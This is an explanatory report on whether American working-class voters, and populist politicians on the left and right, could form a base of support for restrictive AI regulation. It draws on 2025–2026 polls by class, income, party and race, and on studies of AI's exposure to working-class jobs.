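# Working-class voters, populist politics and support for AI regulation

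## Who counts as working class, and what would make them a base for AI regulation?

Working-class voters are people with a low position in the labor market, as measured by education, income, occupation or wealth. Pollsters most often define them as voters without a four-year college degree, a group that casts more than half the votes in US elections. Politicians in both parties compete to speak for them, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a new subject for those politicians. Employers may use AI to replace workers, its data centers need a lot of land and electricity, and a few very rich companies build the leading systems.

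Campaigners who want to slow or restrict AI would gain a lot if working-class voters formed a base for their cause. A base is a group of voters that supports a policy, cares enough to act on it, and has leaders or organizations to act through. Disliking AI is not enough, because a person can distrust chatbots and have no opinion on any bill, or tell a pollster that she supports a bill and then vote based on grocery prices.

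### Five ways to measure class

Pollsters mostly sort people by education, because the question is easy to ask and the answer seldom changes after early adulthood. Household income is a more direct measure of means, but it moves with age, family size and local prices. Occupation comes closest to the everyday picture of a worker, though it needs detailed questions and fits retired people badly. Some researchers build composite measures, which combine several such facts and may add wealth, in the form of home ownership or savings. That separates a low earner who owns her house outright from one on the same pay who could not cover three months without work. The remaining method is self-identification: ask people whether they are working class. (There is also the Marxist definition, which Reason contrasts with the degree-based one: anyone who depends on wages to survive. It would take in a good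 many salaried surgeons.)

These methods pick out very different groups of people. In January 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 8,512 US adults how well the term "working class" describes them. Sixty percent answered "extremely" or "very" well, up from 54% in 2024. *Who Sees Themselves as Working Class?* (Shepard, Hartig and colleagues, 2026) compares those answers with the respondents' education, income, finances and jobs.

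| Measure | Group | Share who call themselves working class |
|---|---|---|
| Education | No four-year degree | 66% |
| | Four-year degree or more | 50% |
| Family income | Lower | 57% |
| | Middle | 67% |
| | Upper | 50% |
| Financial stress | High | 61% |
| | Medium | 65% |
| | Low | 50% |
| Type of work | Blue-collar | 77% |
| | All other workers | 61% |

Half of college graduates call themselves working class, and a third of non-graduates do not. Census figures cited by Reason show that nearly 38% of Americans had a bachelor's degree in 2022, so about three in ten people who call themselves working class are graduates. Middle earners are also more likely than low earners to call themselves working class, perhaps because many people on low incomes are retired, studying or out of work, and people associate the term with having a job.

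The financial stress scale combines three answers: whether people can pay their bills in full, whether they have savings to cover three months of expenses, and how comfortably their household lives. Even among those who can pay, have the savings and live comfortably, half call themselves working class. Blue-collar workers come closest to agreeing that they are working class, but Pew defines them narrowly, as people who do manual or physical labor in one of five groups of industries, including manufacturing and construction, transportation, and hospitality and service. This excludes a call-center agent without a degree, who is working class by education but does no manual labor, even though her job involves the kind of text and speech that AI handles.

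Whether people call themselves working class also varies with party and race. Sixty-seven percent of Republicans and people who lean Republican do so, compared with 55% on the Democratic side, and Shepard and colleagues found that a difference remained after they accounted for education, income, occupation and other factors. The gap is widest among upper-income people, with 61% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats using the label. Among adults without a degree, 71% of White people call themselves working class, compared with 53% of Black people. Black graduates are, if anything, slightly more likely to use the term than Black non-graduates. A poll on AI that compares the self-described working class with everyone else is therefore partly comparing Republicans with Democrats, and White people with Black people.

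The total also depends on how the question is worded. Gallup asks people to choose from several classes, including both "working" and "middle", and about 45% chose working or lower class in results republished by FinChannel. Republicans are still more likely than Democrats to put themselves in the working or lower class with this wording, by 46% to 35% in Gallup's 2024 figures, as reported by Deseret News (2024).

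None of these measures is the correct one. Education is practical to use because almost every poll on AI records it, as do election surveys. But it is a broad measure that puts a prosperous building contractor in the same group as a part-time cleaner.

### How large the group is

People without a four-year degree cast 57% of the votes in the 2024 House elections, according to ABC News' *National Exit Poll*. That is a little below their share of the adult population, because graduates are more likely to vote. Their share of the vote may have shifted somewhat in the 2026 midterms, when turnout was lower.

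Journalists often write "working class" when they mean White voters without degrees, a smaller group. The political scientist David Hopkins puts this group at about 40% of the national electorate, and White graduates at about 30%, in *Democrats Did Better With Non-College White Voters in 2026* (2026). White voters without degrees made up 68% of voters in 1980 and 48% in 2008, according to calculations by the demographer William Frey that appear in Gulf Today's *These are blue collar voters the GOP needs to worry about* (2025). Accounts of working-class opinion that cover only White voters leave out about a third of the non-college voters in the 2024 exit poll, who vote quite differently.

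### Populism on the left and the right

Populism is politics that sets ordinary people against a self-serving elite. Left-wing populists usually define that elite as billionaires, large corporations and the politicians who take their money. Right-wing populists more often name government officials, universities, the news media and supporters of immigration. Both can count technology companies as part of the elite, whether as rich monopolists or as censors and corrupters of the young, which is why AI can bring together politicians who agree on little else.

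Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in a *Guardian* opinion article, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, that "populism versus institutionalism" explains the American politics of AI better than a contest of humans against machines. In their account, President Donald Trump's movement had tied the Republican Party to populism and left Democrats defending established institutions. Trump's support for the AI industry then broke that pattern because it served an economic elite at the expense of protections that populist voters might want. Sanders and Schneier suggested that local opposition to data centers might in time grow into a national movement that could split his coalition. Both writers favor regulation, and their article offers more argument about strategy than evidence about voters, but it identifies an opening that populists in either party could use.

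Being populist is different from being working class. A wealthy person can hold populist views (many upper-income Republicans even call themselves working class), and a cleaner with two jobs may have no interest in attacks on elites. Establishing whether populist politicians bring working-class voters to support AI regulation requires evidence about both the politicians and the voters.

### What kinds of rules are at issue

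Restrictive AI policy means rules that slow, limit or attach conditions to building or using AI. By September 2026 members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow, as Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported, and states and towns had many more. The restrictive proposals fall into six broad types:

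- Workplace limits, which restrict how employers use AI to hire, monitor, discipline or dismiss people, for instance by requiring that a human make the final decision.
- Layoff notice and taxes. Employers would have to disclose or give warning of job cuts that AI causes, or pay a tax when they replace workers with it.
- Child-safety rules for chatbots and similar products, such as age checks and bans on harmful content.
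- Data center moratoriums, which halt the building of data centers for a set period or indefinitely. Local governments can adopt these themselves.
- Testing and liability for developers: companies would have to check their models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents, or pay for the damage their systems cause.
- A halt to advanced AI, under which companies would stop developing systems beyond some level of ability.

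Each type of regulation burdens different people. Layoff notice requirements fall on employers. A data center moratorium takes work from electricians and pipefitters, who are working class by almost any measure. Developer rules and a halt address harms that most people have never experienced, and they matter most to AI safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign for rules against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. So a voter's support for one type of regulation is weak evidence that she supports another.

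The line between placing duties on developers and halting AI is not always clear. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, mainly sets duties for developers, but it would also allow a kind of halt for individual models. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the federal government could restrict a particular model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

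Much of the argument in Washington has been about preemption, in which a federal act overrides or blocks state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. A handful of Republicans had objected that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). (Reporters also called this freeze a "moratorium", but it is separate from data center moratoriums, which stop construction.) Trump then acted without Congress. In his executive order of December 11, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and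 the commerce secretary to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. He also told White House advisers to draft a preemption law that would spare state rules on child safety and data centers. No such law existed by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that any bill must still survive Trump's veto.

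### Four tests of a base

Whether working-class voters are a base for any of these rules depends on four things: whether most of them support the rule, whether they support it more than other voters do, whether it matters much to them compared with other issues (its salience), and whether they have leaders and organizations that will press for it.

Majority support is the easiest to find. Sanders and Schneier cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. When support is that high across the electorate, most large groups of voters will show a majority too. Polls of working-class voters alone, such as the one by the progressive group Working Families Power, can establish that a majority exists but not that support is related to class, because they include no other voters for comparison.

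Comparing support between groups requires a crosstab, a table that breaks a poll question down by group. A large group can supply most of a rule's supporters even if its members are less likely to support it. For example, suppose that 60% of the 57% of voters without degrees support some rule, compared with 70% of graduates (both support figures are invented). Supporters without degrees are then 0.57 × 0.60, or 34.2% of all voters, and graduate supporters are 0.43 × 0.70, or 30.1%. People without degrees make up 53% of the rule's supporters, although their support rate is ten points lower. They also make up 64% of the people who do not support it.

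If *n* is the non-college share of voters, *a* their rate of support and *b* the graduates' rate, the non-college share of supporters is *na* / (*na* + (1 − *n*)*b*). With *n* at 0.57, non-graduates make up most supporters when *a* is more than about three quarters of *b*. For example, if 80% of graduates and 61% of non-graduates back a halt to advanced AI, a campaigner can truthfully say that most supporters of a halt have no degree, even though non-graduates are less likely to support one.

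That claim is useful to a candidate, who cares how many supporters a policy has and may not mind that another group is more supportive. But if both groups support the policy at the same rate, it is popular in general, and there is no reason to expect a specifically working-class movement behind it.

Salience is harder to measure, since people will give a pollster an opinion on matters they never think about. A better sign is what they name without prompting or what they do, such as attending a council meeting, giving money or abandoning a candidate they would otherwise have backed. AI faces strong competition from other issues. Linley Sanders (2026), in *AP Voter Poll*, reported for the Associated Press that most voters in the 2026 midterms named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and that the cost of living and government corruption weighed on many of them.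 AI could still reach voters through those concerns, as a cause of higher electricity bills or as an industry that buys favors in Washington. But a vote against a data center may then be about the bill, which would make it very weak evidence of support for developer testing. Sanders and Schneier found the most active resistance in local disputes of this kind, where progressives and Trump supporters turned out together against data centers, but they acknowledged that it had so far stayed local.

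Whether people's opinions reach a legislature depends on how they are organized. Labor unions could represent working-class voters, but most of these voters don't belong to one, and unions focus on their own members' jobs. Political parties could also represent them, but these voters are split between the two. In 2026, 45% of adults without a degree were Republicans or leaned Republican and 43% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, according to Pew Research Center's *NPORS Party ID, Education 2 Way, No College Degree*. A year earlier, Republicans had led by ten points. Their lead among non-college voters in House elections also shrank, from 13 points in 2024 to 2 in 2026, according to surveys compared in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (Mesa, 2026), although the two surveys used different methods. A politician who wants to lead working-class voters on AI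 has to win over people from both parties or settle for about half of these voters.

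## Are working-class Americans more skeptical of AI than graduates and the well-off?

On most poll questions about AI, Americans of every class give more negative than positive answers. Well-off people are less negative than everyone else, mainly because more of them expect AI to benefit them. Differences by education are less consistent. Adults without a degree are less excited about AI than graduates and more likely to dismiss what it produces, but they are no more likely to be very concerned about it, and graduates are more pessimistic on several subjects.

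### Income and the expected effects of AI

The largest recent poll with a breakdown by income comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,119 US adults from February 17 to 23, 2026 (margin of error ±1.6 points). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) groups respondents by family income, adjusted for household size and the local cost of living. For a household of three, "lower income" meant less than $51,900 a year and "upper income" more than $155,600. Pew asked what effect people expected AI to have on society and on them personally over the next 20 years.

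| Family income | Society: positive | Society: negative | Society: not sure | Personally: positive | Personally: negative | Personally: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 14% | 40% | 19% | 17% | 32% | 27% |
| Middle | 16% | 42% | 11% | 22% | 32% | 16% |
| Upper | 23% | 33% | 8% | 34% | 24% | 11% |

Nearly everyone else expected good and bad effects in equal measure. Lower- and middle-income adults had almost the same views about AI's effect on society. Upper-income adults were less pessimistic, but pessimists still outnumbered optimists among them by ten points. The income gap was wider when people were asked about their own lives. Upper-income adults were twice as likely as lower-income adults to expect a positive effect, and they were the only income group in which more people expected to gain than to lose.

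Lower-income adults differ from upper-income adults more in being less optimistic about AI than in being more pessimistic. The share who expect AI to be good for them is 17 percentage points lower than among upper-income adults, while the share who expect it to be bad is only 8 points higher. Lower-income adults are also 8 points less likely to expect a mixture of good and bad, and 16 points more likely to be unsure.

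A second pollster found a similar divide high up the income scale. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23 and has a margin of error of 3.3 points. Asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, 52% of people in households with more than $200,000 a year expected more good and 41% expected more harm. Majorities in every other income group expected more harm, including 60% of people below $50,000 and 55% in both of the brackets between. Because much of the middle class shares the working class's skepticism, this division suits a populist appeal against an elite better than an appeal to workers alone.

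Other measures of class show a similar but weaker pattern on this question. Fifty-eight percent of adults without a degree expected more harm in daily life, compared with 51% of graduates. Among the 800 respondents with jobs, 59% of those who called their work blue-collar expected more harm, compared with 50% of those who called it white-collar. A quarter of those with jobs described their work as "something else".

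A seven-point gap between graduates and others is about the smallest that a poll of this size can detect. Quinnipiac University's overall margin is what a simple random sample of about 880 people would have. If 38% of them are graduates, in line with the census, there are 335 graduates and 547 others, and the margin on the difference is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/335 + 0.25/547), or roughly 6.8 points. By the same rule of thumb, in the other comparisons by degree below, a gap of 13 or 14 points is well outside the margin, while a gap of three or four may be due to chance.

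The gap also depends on the subject. In education, 64% of both graduates and non-graduates expected AI to do more harm than good. In health care, half of graduates expected more good than harm, compared with 39% of non-graduates, and the share ranged from 34% in the lowest income bracket to 66% in the highest. Quinnipiac also asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 20% of people in the lowest income bracket wanted to rely on a human alone, compared with 8% in the highest. One possible reason, which the poll can't confirm, is that people with good insurance picture AI as an addition to their doctor, while people who struggle to see a doctor picture it as a substitute.

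### Enthusiasm, trust and worry

In many polls, people have to choose between excitement and concern, so the results can't show who feels both or neither. Quinnipiac asked about each separately and found different class patterns. Thirty-eight percent of adults without a degree were "not excited at all" about AI, compared with 24% of graduates. But nearly equal shares were "very concerned", at 38% of non-graduates and 39% of graduates. When those who were "somewhat concerned" are included, the figures are 86% of graduates and 77% of non-graduates. Non-graduates were twice as likely to say they were not concerned at all, though only 10% did.

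People who think AI is a gimmick or has little to do with them can be neither excited nor worried about it. Twenty-two percent of non-graduates said AI currently has no impact on their daily lives, compared with 7% of graduates. For some non-graduates, a low opinion of AI probably amounts to indifference, which would make them hard to mobilize.

Graduates and non-graduates were about equally likely to distrust information that AI generates, but more non-graduates distrusted it strongly. Seventy-six percent of non-graduates and 77% of graduates thought they could trust it "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". Thirty-two percent of non-graduates chose "hardly ever", compared with 19% of graduates. Graduates mostly seem to regard AI as a tool that needs checking, whereas more non-graduates reject its output outright. Trust in AI's answers is only weak evidence of trust in the companies that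 make it.

Familiarity with AI explains part of the pattern. A quarter of non-graduates said they knew "hardly anything" about AI, compared with 9% of graduates, and a third of non-graduates volunteered that they had never used AI tools, compared with 16% of graduates. Across all adults, those who said they knew hardly anything were the least excited, with 54% "not excited at all". They were also the least worried, with 31% "very concerned", compared with half of those who said they knew a great deal. People who know little about AI seem uninterested in it more than worried about it.

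People who use AI also tend to be more enthusiastic about it. An Economist/YouGov poll of March 6 to 9, 2026 found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among those who had seen AI in use but had never used it themselves, 62% expected this and only 4% expected mostly positive effects (YouGov 2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that 41% of lower-income people use chatbots, compared with 66% of upper-income adults.

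Poorer people may avoid AI because they expect nothing good from it, so trying it won't necessarily win them over. Pew asked non-users why they stay away, and 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, twice as many as cited not knowing how to use it. Wider use also doesn't always go with more favorable views. Two thirds of people under 30 use chatbots, more than in any older group, yet 48% of people under 30 expect AI to harm society, also the highest share of any age group. What people use AI for may matter more than whether they use it. In the Quinnipiac poll, half of employed graduates used AI to do their jobs, against 22% of employed non-graduates, so graduates have had more chance to see it save them time.

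### Polls in which graduates are gloomier

Some pollsters have found graduates more pessimistic about AI. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,604 adult citizens about AI's effects on the US economy from May 29 to June 1 (margin of error 3.5 points). In *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*, Weimer (2026) wrote of a "stronger sense of foreboding" among college graduates, because 32% of them expected effects "more negative than positive".

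The figure for all adults was 29%, though, so graduates were only slightly more pessimistic. They were also slightly more likely to expect mainly positive effects, at 16% against 14%. If "college graduates" means everyone with a four-year degree, who made up 36% of the sample, then about 27% of non-graduates chose "more negative than positive" and about 13% chose "more positive than negative". The gaps between graduates and non-graduates, five and three points, are too small to establish which group is more pessimistic. Since graduates gave both answers more often, they may just have been more willing to choose a side.

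Elon University found wider differences in an older poll, apparently from 2023, which asked about the effects of AI by 2040. Graduates were more likely than people with a high school education or less to expect mainly negative effects on privacy, elections, universities, wealth inequality and civility. But they were far more hopeful about work. 46% thought AI would do more good than harm to people's day-to-day tasks, compared with 21% of the less educated group. This comparison leaves out people who attended college without finishing a four-year degree, so the gap is wider than it would be between graduates and everyone else. Opinion has changed a lot since then, but this mix of hope and worry fits the Quinnipiac results. Graduates see more uses for AI and also more ways it could damage public life, so a campaign about privacy or fake election videos might appeal more to them.

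Education makes even less difference among White people in Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from a firm that tests how messages affect support for Democrats. Its web survey of 8,559 people from January 22 to 25, 2026 found that 43% of White people without a degree and 44% of White graduates were pessimistic about the "future development" of AI. The graduates were somewhat more optimistic, by 46% to 41%, and fewer of them were undecided. As in the Pew survey, the group with less money or schooling had fewer optimists, more people without a view, and about the same share of pessimists.

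The question about AI's future development may also have drawn unusually optimistic answers. Overall, 44% of respondents were optimistic about that development, but only 18% were optimistic when Blue Rose asked about AI's "long-term impact" on "society as a whole". Someone could expect AI to develop impressively and still dislike the result. The slides give figures by class only for the question about future development.

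The way pollsters recruit respondents may also affect the size of the gap between the classes. Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers, and Pew recruits people from randomly chosen addresses and interviews some of them by phone. Blue Rose and YouGov use online panels. Non-graduates who answer surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than other non-graduates, which would narrow the gap. This is a guess, but the two pollsters that sample at random did find the larger gaps.

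### Class beside gender, party, age and race

Whether class matters more than other divisions depends on the attitude. The table shows the share of each group in the Quinnipiac University poll that gave the answer on the left.

| Answer | No degree / degree | Under $50,000 / over $200,000 | Women / men | Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not excited at all about AI | 38% / 24% | 38% / 21% | 36% / 30% | 37% / 33% |
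| Can hardly ever trust its information | 32% / 19% | 36% / 17% | 27% / 27% | 28% / 29% |
| Very concerned about AI | 38% / 39% | 40% / 31% | 44% / 32% | 49% / 28% |
| More harm than good in daily life | 58% / 51% | 60% / 41% | 61% / 49% | 59% / 52% |
| Its leaders do not represent my interests | 43% / 54% | 45% / 48% | 45% / 49% | 54% / 35% |

Excitement and trust vary mainly by class and differ little by gender or party. Strong concern varies by party and gender instead. The income column somewhat overstates the importance of class relative to gender, because it compares only the top and bottom income groups, while the gender column covers the whole population. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern. Women were half as likely as men to expect AI to be good for society (11% against 22%), a wider gap than the nine points between lower- and upper-income adults. When people were asked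 how AI would affect them personally, the income gap was larger, at 17 points against 12 for gender. The party gap was only about five points on both questions.

Party differences may also obscure some working-class worry about AI. Republicans are far less likely than Democrats to be very concerned about AI, and non-college voters are more Republican than graduates. Republicans were also the most hopeful about their own prospects in the late-spring Economist/YouGov poll, with 46% expecting AI to affect them positively and 28% negatively, while Democrats and independents were more likely to expect a negative effect than a positive one (YouGov 2026). If party loyalty keeps some non-graduates from worrying, perhaps because a Republican president supports the industry, then graduates and non-graduates of the same party could differ more than the overall figures suggest. Only a breakdown by education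 within each party could settle this.

Pollsters disagree about whether younger or older Americans are more pessimistic about AI. Pew found that 48% of people under 30 expect it to harm society, the highest share of any age group, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. But in an Economist/YouGov poll of May 9 to 11, 2026, under-30s were the most optimistic about AI's long-term effects, at 33%, while 25% of all respondents were optimistic and 51% pessimistic (YouGov 2026). Blue Rose also found young adults more optimistic than old ones. The evidence on income looks fairly consistent by comparison.

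Accounts of the "White working class" pay too little attention to race. In the Blue Rose Research survey, 33% of Black people and 36% of Hispanic people were pessimistic about AI's development, compared with 43% of White people without a degree. The ten-point gap between Black people and White non-graduates is much larger than the one-point gap between White graduates and White non-graduates. Pew also found that Black and Hispanic adults were less likely than White adults to expect AI to harm society, and more likely to be unsure. Generalizing from White non-graduates would overestimate how pessimistic working-class Americans are.

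### Changes since 2025

Americans have become more negative about AI, though pollsters differ on how fast. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac found a steeper rise on its question about daily life, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, but almost no change in trust. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) reported that 52% of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed in June were more concerned than excited, only slightly more than the 50% a year earlier. Most of the increase on that question came between 2021 and 2023, when the share rose from 37% to 52%.

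Gallup and Pew reported these changes by age, and Quinnipiac reported them only for the public as a whole. None reported them by class, so it is unclear whether working-class opinion of AI has worsened faster than other Americans'. Young adults' views changed most. McClain and Park found that between 2025 and 2026 the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 47% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 52% to 47%. Gallup found that young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly dropped from 30% to 20%.

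Age complicates any future comparison by education. Many people in their early twenties are still studying for a degree, and pollsters count them as non-college adults. If young people keep turning against AI, non-college opinion will appear to grow more negative, even if electricians and cleaners in their fifties have not changed their minds.

### What "not sure" may mean

Uncertainty is one of the clearest class differences in the Pew survey. Lower-income adults were more than twice as likely as upper-income adults to be unsure about AI's effect on society (19% against 8%) and on themselves (27% against 11%). Excluding adults who were unsure about the effect on society widens the class gap in expecting harm to society from seven points to 13, with 49% of the remaining lower-income adults expecting harm, compared with 36% of the remaining upper-income adults.

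Unsure lower-income adults could matter a good deal if they are open to persuasion. If all of them came to expect AI to have a positive effect on society, optimists would make up 33% of the lower-income group, still fewer than the 40% who are pessimists. If all those unsure about AI's effect on them personally came to expect a benefit, the current result would reverse, with 44% expecting to gain and 32% to lose. Industry therefore has as much reason as its critics to try to persuade these people, and its best chance is to show them some direct benefit.

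Two YouGov polls give a little evidence of which way unsure people lean. The first, on May 9 to 11, seems to have offered no "don't know" option on the pace of AI. In that poll, 71% said it was too fast, 27% about right and 2% too slow. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question with a "don't know" option, which 12% chose, while 65% said "too fast" and 22% "about right". Without the option, "too fast" was 6 points higher and "about right" 5 points higher, an almost even split. People with a firm view, by contrast, chose "too fast" over "about right" by about three to one. Differences this small could come from sampling error, but they give no sign that unsure people are secretly hostile to AI.

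Over a longer period, skepticism has grown. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34% and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. The polls interviewed different people each time, so nobody can trace who changed, but the simplest reading is that many people who made up their minds during that year decided against AI.

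Quinnipiac's question about who leads AI development comes closest to a populist complaint, and here again non-graduates differed from graduates in being less certain. Among non-graduates, 43% said that the people and organizations leading AI development do not represent their interests, and 49% said they did not know enough to answer, compared with 54% and 40% of graduates. Only 5% of non-graduates and 4% of graduates felt represented. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% felt unrepresented, compared with 29% of those who knew hardly anything. A populist could infer that working-class voters will come to share the complaint once they hear more about the industry. It might equally be that people who already resent technology companies read more about them.

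People who are unsure about AI may also be paying little attention to it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of lower-income adults had heard nothing at all about chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults. Age also plays a part, since 29% of people 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect them, and some of them live on small pensions. All of these polls cover adults, many of whom do not vote. In the Economist/YouGov sample of late May, 26% were not registered and 35% had not voted for president in 2024. People with low incomes and no firm view of AI are probably overrepresented among nonvoters, so the share of working-class voters who are persuadable is likely to be smaller than the share of working-class adults who are unsure.

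## Does AI threaten working-class jobs in a way that could move votes?

Predictions of a working-class revolt against AI usually assume four steps. First, AI takes over much of the work that people without degrees do, which researchers call exposure. Second, those people notice and fear for their jobs. Third, they blame AI or the companies that sell it, rather than immigrants, foreign competitors or the president. Fourth, they vote for candidates who promise to restrain AI. Each step is likely to hold for only some of the voters left from the previous one. If that share is 60% every time, only about 13% of working-class voters (0.6⁴) will vote for those candidates for this reason.

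Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet argued in *Sociotropic Politics* (1981) that Americans vote more on the state of the national economy than on their own finances. A plumber with plenty of work might therefore vote against AI because he expects it to put other people out of a job.

### Which jobs AI affects

Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by breaking it into tasks and judging which ones AI could do or speed up. High exposure does not always mean job loss. If AI can do half of a bookkeeper's tasks, her employer might dismiss her, give her twice as many accounts, or lower prices and hire more bookkeepers.

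Industrial robots mostly replaced people doing routine manual work, but language models affect a different group. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues rated the tasks in US occupations and found exposure at every pay level, though it tended to be greater in higher-paid jobs. Workers without degrees are exposed too. In *Generative AI and Jobs* (2023), a study for the International Labour Organization, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond rated 24% of clerical tasks as highly exposed and another 58% as moderately exposed. No other broad group of occupations had more than about 4% of its tasks rated highly exposed. Many American clerks, receptionists and call-center agents have no degree, so AI divides the working class between those who work at a screen or on the phone and those who cook, lift, drive or build. That division has probably widened since these 2023 studies, because AI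 systems can now carry out long computer tasks on their own.

There is less evidence of actual job losses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to follow employment after ChatGPT's release. In the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now*, by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon (2026), put the current effect at about 3% of workers, based on a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers from July 30 to August 4, 2026. A survey of workers may miss people who lost a job and haven't found another.

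Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%, as Fortune (2025) reported. That forecast was about office work, and the layoffs that companies have linked to AI have come largely from technology firms.

### Alex Karp's prediction

Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis software company Palantir, expects AI to shift economic power between the two parties' voters. Munis (2026), in *Palantir CEO says AI ‘will destroy’ humanities jobs*, quotes him telling CNBC that it "disrupts humanities trained, largely Democratic voters" and reduces their economic power. He thinks it increases the power of vocationally trained, working-class voters, who are often men. If Karp is right, those voters have a reason to welcome AI, and campaigners for restrictions would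 do better to seek support among graduates.

The first half of this fits the exposure studies fairly well, although programmers and accountants are as exposed as people who studied philosophy. The evidence for the second half is weaker. AI creates work for electricians and pipefitters, but much of it ends when the building is finished. *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025) describes a proposed data center campus in Lordstown, Ohio, that would employ an estimated 1,600 people at the peak of construction and 120 permanently. Office workers who lose their jobs will also hire fewer builders, and some may retrain and compete for building work.

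Karp's prediction also leaves out office workers without degrees, such as medical billing clerks, who have more to fear from AI than most lawyers. Karp doesn't seem to expect working-class voters to be grateful. He warned in June that executives who boast of AI layoffs could turn workers and voters against them (Fore, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp says executives who brag about their AI cuts*).

### Who feels threatened

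Workers of every class expect AI to be bad for jobs in general. The classes differ much more about their own jobs, and which class is more pessimistic depends on the question asked.

From June 11 to 16, 2026, the market research company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 people who had jobs or were looking for one (margin of error ±2.7 points) for Groundwork Collaborative, a liberal economic policy group. The group's *AI at Work* (2026) gives the results by education and pay, and Semafor reported a further comparison by income. The table shows these results alongside Quinnipiac University's March poll.

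| Survey | Answer | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce the number of jobs | 73% (blue-collar) | 71% (white-collar) |
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | 22% (blue-collar) | 32% (white-collar) |
| Quinnipiac University | Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | 30% (no degree) | 30% (degree) |
| Groundwork Collaborative | AI will improve my job | 19% (under $50,000) | 40% ($100,000 or more) |
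| Groundwork Collaborative | AI will replace my job | 10% (under $50,000) | 5% (high-wage) |

The gap between 19% and 40%, like the income gap in Pew's survey, mostly reflects how few low-paid workers expect to benefit from AI, not how many fear it. Among workers earning under $50,000, just over a fifth thought AI would make their job harder or less fulfilling, 10% expected it to replace them, and 19% expected it to improve their job. Almost all of the remaining workers, who make up nearly half the group, must have said AI would not affect their job, because the only other option was to skip the question. Half of the workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no degree never use AI at work, so many of them may see no connection between AI and their jobs.

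The same survey found far more pessimism about work in general. Sixty-seven percent expected AI to make the worker experience worse, and 30% expected it to improve. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) describes this view as consistent across education and income. The wording probably raised the share of pessimists, since people had to choose between two statements, and the negative one combined job losses with pressure to produce more. The full questionnaire, in Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), also includes a question that comes closer to populism. Fifty-one percent said that only or mostly business owners and executives would benefit from AI at work, and 6% said only or mostly workers would.

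In the Quinnipiac poll, equal shares of graduates and non-graduates were concerned about their own jobs, but 12% of non-graduates were "very concerned", compared with 7% of graduates. The ten-point gap between blue- and white-collar workers is close to the smallest that the poll could detect with 800 interviews of employed people. There is firmer evidence that blue-collar workers were more likely to be "not concerned at all" (60%, compared with 41% of white-collar workers). Workers in households with incomes under $50,000 were the most likely to be very concerned, at 14%, compared with 6% in households above $200,000. Low-paid office and service workers may account for some of that difference.

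These shares are smaller still as a proportion of all adults, because many adults have no job. In the poll, 60% of non-graduates were employed, and 12% of those workers were very concerned that AI will make their job obsolete. That is about 7% of all non-graduates. The figure for graduates is about 5%.

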